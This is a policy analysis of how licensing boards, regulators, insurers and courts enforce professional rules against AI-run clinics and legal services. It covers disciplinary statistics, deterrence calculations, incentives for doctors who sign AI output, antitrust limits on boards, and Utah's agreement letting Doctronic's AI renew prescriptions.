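Complete records of an AI-run clinic's cases help patients only if somebody with the power to act looks at them. Licensing boards, the clinic's own patients and many others have that power, but most wait for a complaint. The fourth condition, that the state punishes violations, therefore depends heavily on whether anyone notices the harm.

### The enforcers

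| Enforcer | Whom it can reach | What it can impose | What usually sets it in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and accountancy boards | Licensees, plus licensed firms in accounting; others mostly through a court | Reprimand, fine, probation, suspension, loss of licence | Complaints, and reports that the law requires |
| Bar authorities and state supreme courts | Lawyers; others through warning letters, referrals and lawsuits | Reprimand, suspension, disbarment | Complaints |
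| PCAOB | Firms that audit public companies or brokers, and their staff | Fines, bars, loss of registration | Its own inspections and investigations |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Public companies, their executives and their auditors | Fines, bars, repayment of profits | Tips, corrected accounts, its own reviews |
| State attorneys general | Almost any company or person | Civil penalties, refunds, court orders | Complaints, press reports, insiders |
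| FTC | Most businesses | Refunds, orders to change conduct, sometimes fines | Complaints and its own investigations |
| Criminal prosecutors | Anyone | Prison, fines, forfeiture | Referrals and insiders |
| Insurers | Practices that bill them | Refusal to pay, lawsuits to recover money | Unusual bills |
| Injured clients | The licensee, the firm, sometimes the software maker | Damages | An injury that the client has traced to the service |

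In medicine, few enforcers can both end a doctor's career and fine the company behind her. Utah is unusual because its licensing division can fine anyone who practises without a licence, so it could probably fine an AI company directly. The fines are small, though. As of September 2024, *Administrative Penalties*, the Utah Administrative Code's schedule for medicine, set fines of $5,000 to $10,000 for a first offence of unlawful conduct and $2,000 a day for an ongoing offence. If one citation lists several offences, the most serious one determines the fine.

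### How often boards discipline doctors

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counts serious disciplinary actions, which it defines as those that clearly affect a doctor's ability to practise, such as licence suspensions. It excludes probation. Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* reports an average of 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 physicians, or about one for every 1,200.

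The rate of serious actions varies widely by state. Among the larger boards, Ohio's had the highest rate, at 1.82 per 1,000 doctors, and Indiana's had the lowest, at 0.17. California's main medical board had a rate of 0.73, and Utah's had 0.37. Pennsylvania's board, which licenses almost 56,000 doctors, reported no serious actions in 2023.

Oshel and Steinbrook assume that doctors are about equally good everywhere, so they attribute the differences in rates to the boards. That is probably mostly right, since Ohio's doctors are surely not 11 times worse than Indiana's. But the rates also depend on how many of a state's licensees work there. According to the Medical Board of California's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025), more than 28,000 of the state's 155,000 licensed physicians have an address elsewhere. A telehealth doctor licensed in all fifty states is counted in each state's total, which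 makes each board look slightly more lenient than it is.

Since 1990, insurers have had to report malpractice payments to a national data bank. According to an analysis cited by Oshel and Steinbrook, 75% of the 9,837 physicians with five or more payments on record by the end of 2023 had never faced any action by a licensing board. Some of these doctors may work in specialties where patients sue often. Hospitals and similar organizations had also restricted 933 physicians as an immediate threat to health or safety, and licensing boards had acted against only 54% of them.

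In California, most complaints end early. The Medical Board of California received 9,707 complaints in the year to June 2025, opened 1,013 investigations and filed 239 formal accusations. It revoked 38 licences, 14 of them for breaking probation. (Many of these outcomes belong to complaints from earlier years.)

The Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026) reports about 12,000 complaints in the following year, up 24%, and a 72% rise in the number waiting in its complaint unit. Cases that go all the way through the attorney general's office take an average of 1,131 days, a little over three years. The board can suspend a doctor sooner in an emergency, and obtained 30 interim suspension orders in 2024–25.

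### Lawyers and unlicensed legal work

California's lawyers face a similar system. The State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) reports a record 21,205 new cases and 154 disciplined attorneys, down from 229 the year before. Sixty-nine of the 154 lost their licences. The state has 278,430 licensed attorneys, according to the State Bar's *State Bar Releases 2025 Digital Annual Report*, so about 0.55 per 1,000 were disciplined. This rate includes milder sanctions, so it isn't directly comparable with the doctors' rate.

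National figures are older. Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide* reports 83,073 complaints and 2,872 publicly disciplined lawyers for 2018, or about one disciplined lawyer for every 29 complaints.

In Illinois, where Nippon is suing OpenAI, the Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) investigates lawyers for the state's supreme court. It received 4,706 requests for investigation in 2024 and filed 46 formal complaints with its hearing board, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *ARDC Releases 2024 Annual Report*. In 2025 it filed 48. Neglect, incompetence and poor communication made up 45% of the allegations it received, but 65% of the misconduct it prosecuted involved dishonesty. Trusting faulty software is careless rather than dishonest, so a lawyer who does it may be less likely to face charges than one who steals from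 a client.

Action against people who never had a law licence is rarer still. The State Bar of California opened 1,223 such cases in the year to June 2025, sent 213 cease-and-desist letters and referred 90 cases to law enforcement. Referrals were down from 208, partly because staff now send only the better-prepared cases. The State Bar went to court eight times, each time to ask a judge for permission to take over the practice of someone who had posed as a lawyer. This remedy suits a practice with a physical office and files, but it is less clear what the State Bar would take over from a chatbot company.

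### Auditors

Unlike most licensing boards, the PCAOB inspects audit firms without waiting for a complaint. It can also punish a firm for weak quality control even if it has found no fault with a particular audit. A regulator would need a similar power over an AI-operated firm, where the important decisions are about the system and not about any one client. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 33 cases about audit work in 2025, of which 11 alleged only failures of quality control, but ten of those 11 involved foreign auditors.

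The median fine was $29,000 for individuals and $175,000 for firms. The PCAOB also permanently barred some auditors from working on public companies' accounts, which is a harsher penalty for most of them than the median fine.

PCAOB enforcement fell sharply after the agency's chair left in July 2025. The agency completed only five of that year's audit cases after the departure, and its total for cases of all kinds fell to 37 from 51. The SEC later removed four of the PCAOB's five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues First Enforcement Order Since January* (2026) describes a July 21, 2026 order against a Hong Kong firm, the first the PCAOB had posted in six months.

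The SEC began 10 accounting and auditing cases in 2025, a fall of 68%, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*. *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (Ho, 2026) reports that a separate count by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found 39 cases against auditors from the two agencies together, down from 58. The SEC's enforcement director said she cared more about the quality of investigations than the quantity. Even if the cases have improved, an auditor deciding how carefully to check her software's work has less reason to fear punishment than she did in 2024.

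### Harms that nobody reports

Complaints work well when patients or clients can see what went wrong, such as when a surgeon operates on the wrong knee or a lawyer stops returning calls. Most complaints about lawyers come from people with personal knowledge of the conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Attorney Discipline Moves Into Public Eye* (2025).

Software errors are often harder to notice. Someone whose stomach bleeds after a week on naproxen may blame bad luck, and a tenant who loses her home because a program miscounted a deadline may think she had a weak case. Some clients are pleased with bad service, as many of Done's patients presumably were when they got the pills they wanted.

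Other professionals could spot errors that clients miss, but they rarely report them. Of the 9,707 complaints to the Medical Board of California, 6,265 came from the public and only 109 from other licensees or professional groups.

Malpractice payments are another possible warning, but they aren't always reported to the data bank. Oshel and Steinbrook criticize a "corporate shield" loophole that allows this. Typically, the patient drops the doctor from the claim and settles with the doctor's employer alone. An AI-operated clinic could settle every claim in the company's name, and the data bank would have no record of those payments for the doctor who signed the prescriptions.

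Suppose the clinic's software doesn't ask about blood thinners in 10,000 visits. If 300 of the patients take blood thinners and six of them are hospitalized, perhaps one will complain to the medical board. California's complaint unit sends roughly one complaint in nine to investigators, so the board will probably never investigate an error that put 300 people at risk. If it does, it may discipline the doctor three years later, after a clinic with 10,000 visits a year has handled another 31,000. The process doesn't require anyone to correct the software.

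Public Citizen has long criticized medical boards for only reacting to complaints when they should also start their own investigations (Connecticut Public, 2021). Boards can find violations that nobody complains about if they look for them. For example, 569 of the 609 citations that the Medical Board of California issued in 2025–26 related to doctors who had failed an audit of their continuing education, a fairly minor offence.

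California's rule for lawyers' client trust accounts is a better model because it doesn't rely on clients to notice a problem. Banks must tell the State Bar whenever a payment from one of these accounts exceeds the balance, and they sent 738 such reports in the year to June 2025. A similar rule could require an AI-operated clinic to report to the board every prescription that conflicts with another drug on the patient's pharmacy record. The board would then learn about the 300 patients from an automatic report, before most of them took the drug.

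### When a violation pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the usual way to think about deterrence in 1968. If people care only about money, a violation pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain, p is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty.

Suppose a company illegally controls an AI-run medical practice and makes $50 on each of 400,000 visits a year, or $20 million in total. If it has a 10% chance of being caught and would then pay $4.5 million, about what Carbon Health and its co-founder together agreed to pay, its gain is more than 40 times its expected penalty of $450,000.

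California's unfair competition law allows much larger penalties, up to $2,500 per violation. If the attorney general proved 10,000 unlawful visits and a judge counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million, more than the whole year's gain. But a 10% chance of that penalty adds only $2.5 million to the expected cost of breaking the law.

| Penalty for the year | Total | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Does the violation pay? |
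|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's $2,000 a day | $0.73 million | $0.07 million | Yes |
| A settlement the size of Carbon Health's | $4.5 million | $0.45 million | Yes |
| $2,500 for each of 10,000 visits | $25 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| $2,500 for each of 400,000 visits | $1 billion | $100 million | No |

The number of violations that a court counts therefore matters more than the maximum penalty for each one. If a court counted all 400,000 visits, which an AI company's logs would make easy, a penalty above $500 per visit would make the violation not worth the risk. Courts sometimes count this way. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

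Raising the chance of getting caught may be more practical than raising the penalty. If the chance were 90%, the $25 million penalty would have an expected cost of $22.5 million, and the violation would no longer be profitable. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

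The 10% is invented, and nobody can measure the real figure without knowing how many violations go undetected. The formula also leaves out some serious consequences. A court can order the company to stop, which also ends future gains, and an executive who might go to prison, as Done's founder did, is unlikely to treat that risk as a business expense.

### The doctor's side of the calculation

Suppose the company offers a doctor an extra $50,000 a year to approve cases without reading them. Losing her licence would cost her $250,000 a year for the 15 years until she retires, or $3.75 million. With the same 10% chance, her expected loss is $375,000, so she should refuse.

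This calculation is the optimistic argument for licensure, and it has two weaknesses. First, the company can pay the doctor more. At 48 seconds a case, three doctors could approve all 400,000 visits. The company could offer each of them $400,000, enough to outweigh the risk, and spend only $1.2 million of its $20 million gain. Second, it could look for doctors with less to lose. Someone who plans to retire in a year risks $250,000, so her expected loss is $25,000. Nearly a quarter of California's licensed physicians are 65 or older, and the company could find three among them even though most would surely turn the job down.

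A 10% chance is also far above what doctors usually face, since the national rate of serious discipline is 0.08%. The $50,000 offer is worth taking financially if the doctor's yearly risk of losing her licence is below about 1.3%. A doctor who signs without reading must run a higher risk than her careful colleagues, but her risk would have to be about 16 times the national rate before money alone gave her a reason to refuse.

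### Dentists, teeth whitening and antitrust law

Boards may hesitate to pursue AI companies because their members often compete with those companies. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) began when beauty salons and shopping-mall kiosks started whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, many of them warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The businesses left the market.

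The FTC treated this as competitors combining to shut out a rival. The board replied that it was a state agency, and states are generally immune from federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the FTC. It held that when active members of a profession control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be a member of the profession. The dissenting justices thought a state agency was immune regardless of who sat on it, and warned that courts would struggle to decide when a profession controlled a board.

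Many boards are vulnerable to this kind of challenge. Eight of the 15 members of California's medical board, for example, are physicians. If the board sent warning letters to an AI clinic that charged half what doctors do, the clinic could argue that its competitors were trying to get rid of it.

Companies quickly used the decision to sue state licensing bodies. Teladoc, a telehealth company, sued the Texas Medical Board in 2015 over a rule that required doctors to see patients in person before prescribing. A federal judge blocked the rule and later refused to dismiss the antitrust claim because he found that the state supervised the board too little. Texas changed its law in 2017, and Teladoc dropped the case. LegalZoom brought a similar claim against the North Carolina State Bar and within months reached a settlement that let it keep selling legal documents in the state.

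The ruling still leaves boards several ways to act. They can ask a judge to stop an AI company, as Pennsylvania did with its complaint about Character.AI. The judge then makes the decision, and FTC staff have advised that a genuine lawsuit does not create antitrust liability. Boards can also discipline a single doctor for careless treatment, which is unlikely to affect competition much. States can add supervision too. In 2015, Oklahoma's governor ordered boards to send such actions to the attorney general for review.

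A warning letter is a licensing board's cheapest tool, and *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* made it riskier to use against companies that might take over the board members' work. That is partly good, because the North Carolina dentists were mainly protecting their incomes. But an honest board with evidence that an AI clinic was hurting people would face the same legal risk until it got the state to review its letter.

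### Private enforcement by insurers, lenders and investors

Lawyers who advise investors would say that companies can't ignore the rules, even though there are so few cases. Before a fund buys a medical company or a bank lends to it, these lawyers usually examine its contracts, and they may have to give a formal opinion that the structure is legal. An insurer can refuse to pay a practice that lay people secretly control, as State Farm did in New York, and a court can refuse to enforce an illegal management contract.

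These risks can cost a company far more than a public penalty. Suppose the owners of the AI clinic want to sell it for $200 million. If the buyer's lawyers see a 10% chance that a court will void the contracts that produce its profits, the buyer may offer $20 million less. That loss is more than 40 times the expected cost of a $4.5 million penalty, and the owners bear it even if no regulator investigates them.

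Investors' lawyers seem to change how companies behave, since many management companies follow California and New Jersey law everywhere, although few have ever faced a lawsuit from either state. A handful of public cases can therefore influence hundreds of private deals. This effect would probably fade if attorneys general stopped bringing cases, because the lawyers would have less to warn their clients about.

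Private enforcement is much better at checking documents than at checking care. A lawyer writing an opinion reads the management contract and confirms that Dr. Reyes owns the shares. The lawyer normally accepts the company's account of how the clinic runs and has no reason to find out that Dr. Reyes spends 48 seconds on each case. The friendly professional corporation arose largely because it gives investors control in a form their lawyers can approve. Carbon Health raised hundreds of millions of dollars from sophisticated investors before California's attorney general alleged that its structure was illegal.

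Some AI companies may also escape this scrutiny. A company that rents its model and its clinicians, and takes payment by credit card, might need no investor, lender or health insurer. Its doctors would probably still want malpractice cover, and the insurer could ask to see how long they spend on each case and charge more for hurried review. But the insurer has a financial reason to do so only if it expects claims, and patients will not bring many if they never learn of the software's mistakes.

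## What licensure rewards and whom it protects

Only licensed clinicians may prescribe, so their signatures are worth money to any company that wants to sell prescriptions. Such a company earns most by automating all the work before the signature and paying as little as possible for the signature itself. The fifth condition fails if this market rewards the licensees who least carefully review what they sign.

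### The market for signatures

Employers already pay for this kind of oversight of human workers. Many states require a nurse practitioner, a nurse with graduate training who can diagnose and prescribe, to have an agreement with a physician who reviews some of her work. Physicians usually charge $500 to $1,200 a month, according to *NP Collaborative Practice Agreements* (2026), a guide from the staffing company DirectShifts. Some charge $5 to $20 per chart instead (DirectShifts' *The Hidden Cost of Hiring an NP in a Supervision State*).

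Those fees don't buy much review time. Tennessee requires the physician to review at least 20% of charts every 30 days. If a nurse practitioner sees 400 patients a month, that is 80 charts. At $150 an hour, a $500 fee pays for two and a half minutes per chart, and a $1,200 fee pays for six.

The fees can also be out of proportion to any supervision provided. Martin and Alexander, in *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, surveyed nurses with advanced training across the country and found fees that often exceeded $6,000 a year and reached $50,000. Nurses in rural areas and in nurse-run private clinics were one and a half to six times more likely to face them.

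Telehealth companies sell access to clinicians in bulk. OpenLoop, the network behind Medvi, advertises that a business can start offering telehealth "in as little as a week". Optum charges $29 for a prescription request that requires no appointment but is subject to a doctor's review. Even if the doctor received the whole $29, it would pay for less than 12 minutes of work at $150 an hour.

Researchers tested the weight-loss part of this market between August and December 2025 by sending a simulated patient to 49 websites. According to epocrates, three clinicians prescribed to the same patient through two or more sites. A clinician may legitimately work for several brands, but one who prescribes twice to the same person has probably not checked the person's identity carefully. Nine sites prescribed after receiving only an upper-body photo, although their own rules required a full-body photo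 or a picture of a scale.

### Which licensees accept

Losing her licence costs a doctor the difference between her income from medicine and what she could earn in other work. If she earns $250,000 as a doctor and could earn $100,000 elsewhere, she loses $150,000 a year. The table is based on an assumed 2% chance each year that a doctor who signs cases unread will lose her licence.

| Doctor | Future losses she takes into account | Smallest extra payment worth the risk |
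|---|---|---|
| Mid-career, with other job offers | $150,000 a year for 15 years | $45,000 a year |
| Newly licensed, with loans due and no other offer | $150,000 a year for 3 years | $9,000 a year |
| Semi-retired, working part-time | $50,000 a year for 2 years | $2,000 a year |

The new doctor has the most to lose. If she counts all 30 years of her career, she should ask for $90,000. But she has a loan payment due this month, and any investigation by the board is years away.

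All these amounts are small for the company. A doctor who approves 600 cases a day for 220 days a year signs 132,000 a year, so even the mid-career doctor's $45,000 comes to 34 cents a case. Her risk of discipline presumably rises with the number of cases she signs, and many doctors would refuse at any price because they think the work is wrong. The refusals matter more, because they mean the check depends heavily on conscience, and the company can keep recruiting until it finds a doctor with fewer scruples.

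### What malpractice insurers do about AI

Malpractice insurers could charge careless signers more, but so far they seem to be deciding mainly whether to cover AI at all.

Doctors who use AI can still get malpractice cover. In October 2025, an executive of The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, said it had no AI exclusion and would still defend a physician if AI played a role in a claim (Medical Economics, *AI on Trial*, 2025). She added that some other insurers were introducing special terms or separate AI policies for practices that rely heavily on AI.

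Medical Protection, a British organisation that protects doctors against claims, has stricter terms. Its *New position* (2025), updated in April 2026, offers help with AI claims only if a human remains the decision-maker. It excludes "fully autonomous" systems, meaning those where no clinician keeps oversight or has the final say. It also excludes claims that arise from a system's defects or technical limitations, which might include an interview that never asks about blood thinners.

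General business insurers have gone further, adding exclusions at recent renewals for claims arising from "autonomous decision-making systems" and "generative outputs", according to Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026). The exclusions apply to general liability policies and to errors and omissions policies, which cover faulty professional services. The law firm Fenwick describes this as the end of "silent AI" cover, under which older policies paid for AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Insurers are excluding the risk until they have enough data to price it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*.

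These terms give an AI-run clinic a second reason to hire a signer. The company may have no insurance for mistakes the software makes when it decides alone, but if a doctor approves each case, her own policy may pay for them.

Medical Protection's terms set no minimum time for a review, and a doctor who approves a case every 48 seconds does formally have the final say. After an injury, though, her insurer could argue that she never exercised oversight. That argument will get easier to make if claim files come to include audit trails and timestamps, as the MPL Association, the malpractice insurers' trade body, suggests they may in *When the Patient Gets the Preview*. If the insurer won, the patient could have a valid claim against a doctor who can't afford to pay it.

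### What licensing does to pay, prices and quality

Professions gain from laws that reserve work for them, and they lobby for such laws. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) presents a database of licensing laws from 1870 to 2020. In nine major occupations, states became more than 20 percentage points more likely to regulate the work within five years of a state professional association's founding. But states also licensed riskier occupations earlier and more often. A profession's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence about whether the rule protects anyone.

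Estimates of how much a licence adds to pay have mostly come down. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2009) found that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed ones, based on a telephone survey of 2,513 people with a response rate of 17.9%. *Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing* (Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner, 2018) used a much larger government survey from late 2012 and put the difference at about 7.5%. Some of that difference pays for years of training, as Brookings (2018) points out, so restricted competition doesn't explain all of it.

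Redbird (2017), in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages, but does increase access to occupations*, followed 4.5 million workers over 30 years and found that pay barely changed after states passed licensing laws. The number of workers in the licensed occupation rose by more than 7%, perhaps because a published route into a job helps people without connections. Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018), in *A Response to "New Closed Shop"*, contrast this result with many studies in which licensing raised wages and reduced employment.

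Kleiner and Soltas's *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022) reached nearly the opposite result from Redbird's. It compared occupations that some states license and others don't, such as opticians and electricians. Licensing raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which offset about 80% of the higher prices, but the total value that workers and customers got from the occupation still fell by about 12%.

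Kleiner and Soltas say their main findings are uninformative about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When they extrapolate to such occupations, licensing appears to raise what customers are willing to pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile overall. An extrapolation is weak evidence, but it's a reason not to apply results about opticians to surgeons.

The studies of quality are even less conclusive. The Institute for Justice, an advocacy group that campaigns against licensing, lists 29 in its *Appendix C*. Twelve found no effect, nine had mixed results, five found that licensing improved quality and three found that it made quality worse. All three studies of accountants found no effect, though two examined a rule requiring extra education, not the licence itself. None of the 29 covers lawyers. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues,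 2024) found that stricter licensing of home-improvement workers was associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction, though homeowners can judge that work much better than patients can judge a prescription.

The best medical evidence comes from emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which began allowing nurse practitioners to work without a physician's supervision in December 2016. The number of nurse practitioners on duty varied for reasons unrelated to the patients, which let Chan and Chen (2022) compare them with physicians across 1.1 million visits in *The Productivity of Professions*. Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer and cost 7% more to treat, and their rate of preventable hospital stays in the next 30 days was higher by 20% of the average. Deaths did not clearly differ. The gaps in length of stay and cost were smaller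 for simpler cases, and a randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen physician in 38% of pairs.

The American Medical Association publicises these results in *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. They are good evidence that a physician's longer training helps when she treats the patient herself, but not that signing somebody else's chart would have closed the gap. In an AI-operated clinic, she mostly signs charts. A 2016 study by Morris Kleiner and colleagues, which bears more directly on that role, found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's check-up by 3 to 16%, with no measurable effect on infant deaths.

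### The argument that licensure denies people cheap help

Critics of licensing can put the case against a compulsory signature in four steps:

1. Many people now get no professional help.
2. Licensing rules are part of the reason.
3. Software could give these people help that is better than nothing.
4. Requiring a licensee to approve the help would put it out of their reach.

Legal help and medical care are both in short supply in the United States. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, reported that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) reports that the average wait for a doctor's appointment in 15 large cities is 31 days, up from 21 in 2004. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD,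 a group of mostly rich countries.

Economists disagree about how far licensing and related rules are to blame. Gottlieb and Nicholson emphasise limits on training places. After a federal committee predicted in 1981 that the country would have 145,000 too many physicians by 2000, Congress ended its subsidies to medical schools, and the number of graduates hardly grew for two decades. The White House's economists argue that there are more physicians per person than ever and that federal rules have steered them to the wrong places, according to Health Capital Topics' *Trump Administration’s 2026 Economic Report Targets Physician Markets*. Admitting more lawyers would still leave many people without legal help, because a tenant who can't pay $300 an hour might not be able to pay $100 either.

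For a lot of routine work, software is plausibly better than having no professional help. An opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*, co-written by former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel, argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing (Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The American Medical Association's chief executive replied that physicians have to stay involved.

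But some people who use the software would otherwise have had legal help. Graciela Dela Torre turned to ChatGPT after dismissing a lawyer who had advised her correctly. People who rely on software alone also have less recourse if it is wrong. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) explains that a nonlawyer generally isn't liable for legal malpractice, because the duty involved comes from the relationship between lawyer and client.

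The argument is weakest on cost, at least in medicine. At $150 an hour, a 48-second approval costs $2 and a five-minute review costs $12.50. The extra $10.50 matters to a clinic that charges $30 a month, but few patients would have to go without care because of it. Ten million five-minute reviews a year would occupy about 470 doctors full-time, a small share of the country's doctors.

The cost of review is a bigger problem in law. A lawyer might need 30 minutes to check a tenant's answer to an eviction claim, which costs $75 at the same rate of $150 an hour, and the tenant may need several documents checked. A tenant who is behind on her rent could well go without help because of that cost.

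Cheaper work doesn't guarantee cheaper services either. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), who all work for an AI company, argue in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that clients may move some work to lower-priced law firms while the prices of the most expensive ones don't fall. *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from AFT, a union that represents nurses, quotes Michael Massey, a resident physician who expects companies to design medical AI to bill as much as possible for each visit. He also thinks fewer doctors would choose primary care if hospitals gave that work to AI, which could leave patients more dependent on the software.

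### The argument that a licence gives someone a reason to refuse

Defenders of licensure can reply that a person with her own licence has more reason to refuse an order than an ordinary employee does. Kleiner and Krueger write that if a licence raises a worker's income, the threat of losing that income could encourage her to keep up standards. Gittleman and colleagues add that the threat means little to someone who can move to other work without losing much. So the higher pay that critics count as a cost to consumers also makes discipline a stronger deterrent. If AI drives down the pay for licensed work, it will weaken that deterrent.

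This argument succeeds only if losing the licence would be worse for the licensee than defying her employer, and the employer would find it hard to replace her. Her refusal must also either stop the harm or alert somebody who can stop it.

Doctors have a lot to lose, but they depend on employers more than they used to. Gottlieb and Nicholson report that 41% of physicians practised alone in 1983 and only 12% do now, while health systems employ 55%. However, Blair and Chung (2024), in *Licensure as a Credential*, found that a licence gave workers some protection from unemployment in both the 2008 recession and the pandemic. That protection should make licensees a little more willing to resign.

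The outcomes for people who refused or reported are less encouraging. Done dismissed clinicians who would not go along with its practices, and Mark Surrey lost his fertility practice for two years or more after he refused to dismiss a colleague. The staffing company EmCare dismissed Raymond Brovont, an emergency doctor in Kansas, in 2017 after he objected to a policy that left his department without a physician whenever he had to answer an emergency elsewhere in the hospital. A jury later awarded him more than $20 million. An award of that size is a serious deterrent to employers, but it came only after he had lost his job and sued.

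Roger Balla was the in-house lawyer of a company that planned to sell defective dialysis machines. He told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale, and the company dismissed him. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois supreme court refused to let him sue for retaliation, partly because it reasoned that he didn't need this protection when the conduct rules already obliged him to report the danger. Courts in some other states, including California, have since been more willing to let in-house lawyers sue.

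In 2009 two nurses in Winkler County, Texas, wrote anonymously to the state medical board about a doctor at their hospital. The county sheriff, a friend of the doctor, tracked them down. The hospital dismissed them, and prosecutors charged them with misusing official information. Prosecutors later dropped the case against one nurse, and a jury acquitted the other in 2010. The nurses sued and settled for $750,000. The doctor eventually gave up his licence.

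Cases like these make the danger look greater than it is, since a doctor whose employer listens to her has no reason to sue. They also show that licensees sometimes refuse at great personal sacrifice, which supports the defenders' view of what a licence can do. But refusing took courage as well as a licence, and an AI-operated firm that hires only two or three signers can choose people who lack that courage.

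### Changing the incentives

A limit on caseloads, like the federal one for cervical smears, would force the company to hire more signers. At 96 AI cases a day, 400,000 visits a year would take 19 doctors instead of three. The company would have much more trouble finding 19 doctors who sign without reading, and any of them could become a witness. The limit would have to apply to a doctor's total across all employers, because clinicians already sign for several websites at once.

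Supervision limits raise prices. DirectShifts attributes monthly fees of $1,500 to $2,500 in states such as California and Texas to caps on the number of nurse practitioners per physician. A cap on AI review would also raise its price, which would give signers more bargaining power, but patients would pay the increase. The cap should therefore be looser for routine renewals than for new prescriptions.

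A ban on payment per approval would remove a doctor's most direct incentive to approve the software's choice. New York already forbids a nurse practitioner and her collaborating physician to split fees, according to the New York State Education Department's *Practice Requirements*. But a company that pays doctors a salary can still set a daily quota. It would help more to pay them by the hour and forbid bonuses or dismissals based on how often they approve the software's choices.

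California already protects some refusals. Section 2056 of its Business and Professions Code makes it against public policy to end a doctor's job or contract principally because she argued for medically appropriate care. This could help Dr. Reyes, whose share-transfer agreement depends on a contract that the company can end at any time, but she would have to prove the company's motive after losing her practice. Companies could also be required to tell the board whenever they replace a reviewer and to include her refusal rate. If companies repeatedly replace doctors who refuse 8% of cases with doctors who refuse none, the board will have reason to investigate.

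*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) suggests a new credential whose holder would be strictly liable for any AI output she signs. That would make careless signing expensive for a doctor with savings or insurance. Without a minimum insurance requirement, though, companies would look for signers who have neither, and a patient can't collect much from a semi-retired doctor with a small pension. Strict liability would also recreate the moral crumple zone by punishing careful reviewers for errors they had no chance of catching.

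The most promising change is probably to stop the company from choosing its own reviewer. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar idea in a 2013 study of 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

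Random assignment would be easier for an AI-run clinic than for a factory, since any suitable doctor licensed in the state could review its cases remotely. The clinic would pay into a fund, and the board would assign the doctors, pay them from the fund and receive their reports. The state would have to supervise the scheme actively, because a board of practising doctors would be setting a charge on a competitor. The fee also has to be high enough to pay for careful review. If the board pays $5 a chart, it will get the same two-minute reviews that the market already sells.

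## Waiving the human licence or licensing the AI service

Assigning independent reviewers to an AI-run clinic would help only while the law requires a reviewer. A state can drop that requirement in at least three ways. It can suspend the rule for one service, as Utah has begun to do for prescription renewals. It can license an AI system to perform a particular function, such as prescribing. Or it can license the company that runs the system as a new kind of healthcare provider.

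The naproxen case closely resembles a real one, since naproxen and apixaban, a common blood thinner, are both on the list of drugs that one company's AI may renew under its agreement with Utah.

### The rules that Utah suspended

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it sign regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts that temporarily and conditionally suspend named rules for one AI service. The agency that normally enforces those rules must also sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose is to gather evidence on whether a rule should change. An agreement lasts up to 12 months at first, and the office may extend it twice.

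The first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and the company signed the contract in October 2025, although it is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It lets Doctronic's AI renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

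The licensing division made two main promises. It won't treat the AI's renewals as unlawful conduct, including unlicensed practice, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. It also won't discipline a doctor for relying on the AI if she only serves as the named prescriber and doesn't interact directly with a patient or another healthcare provider.

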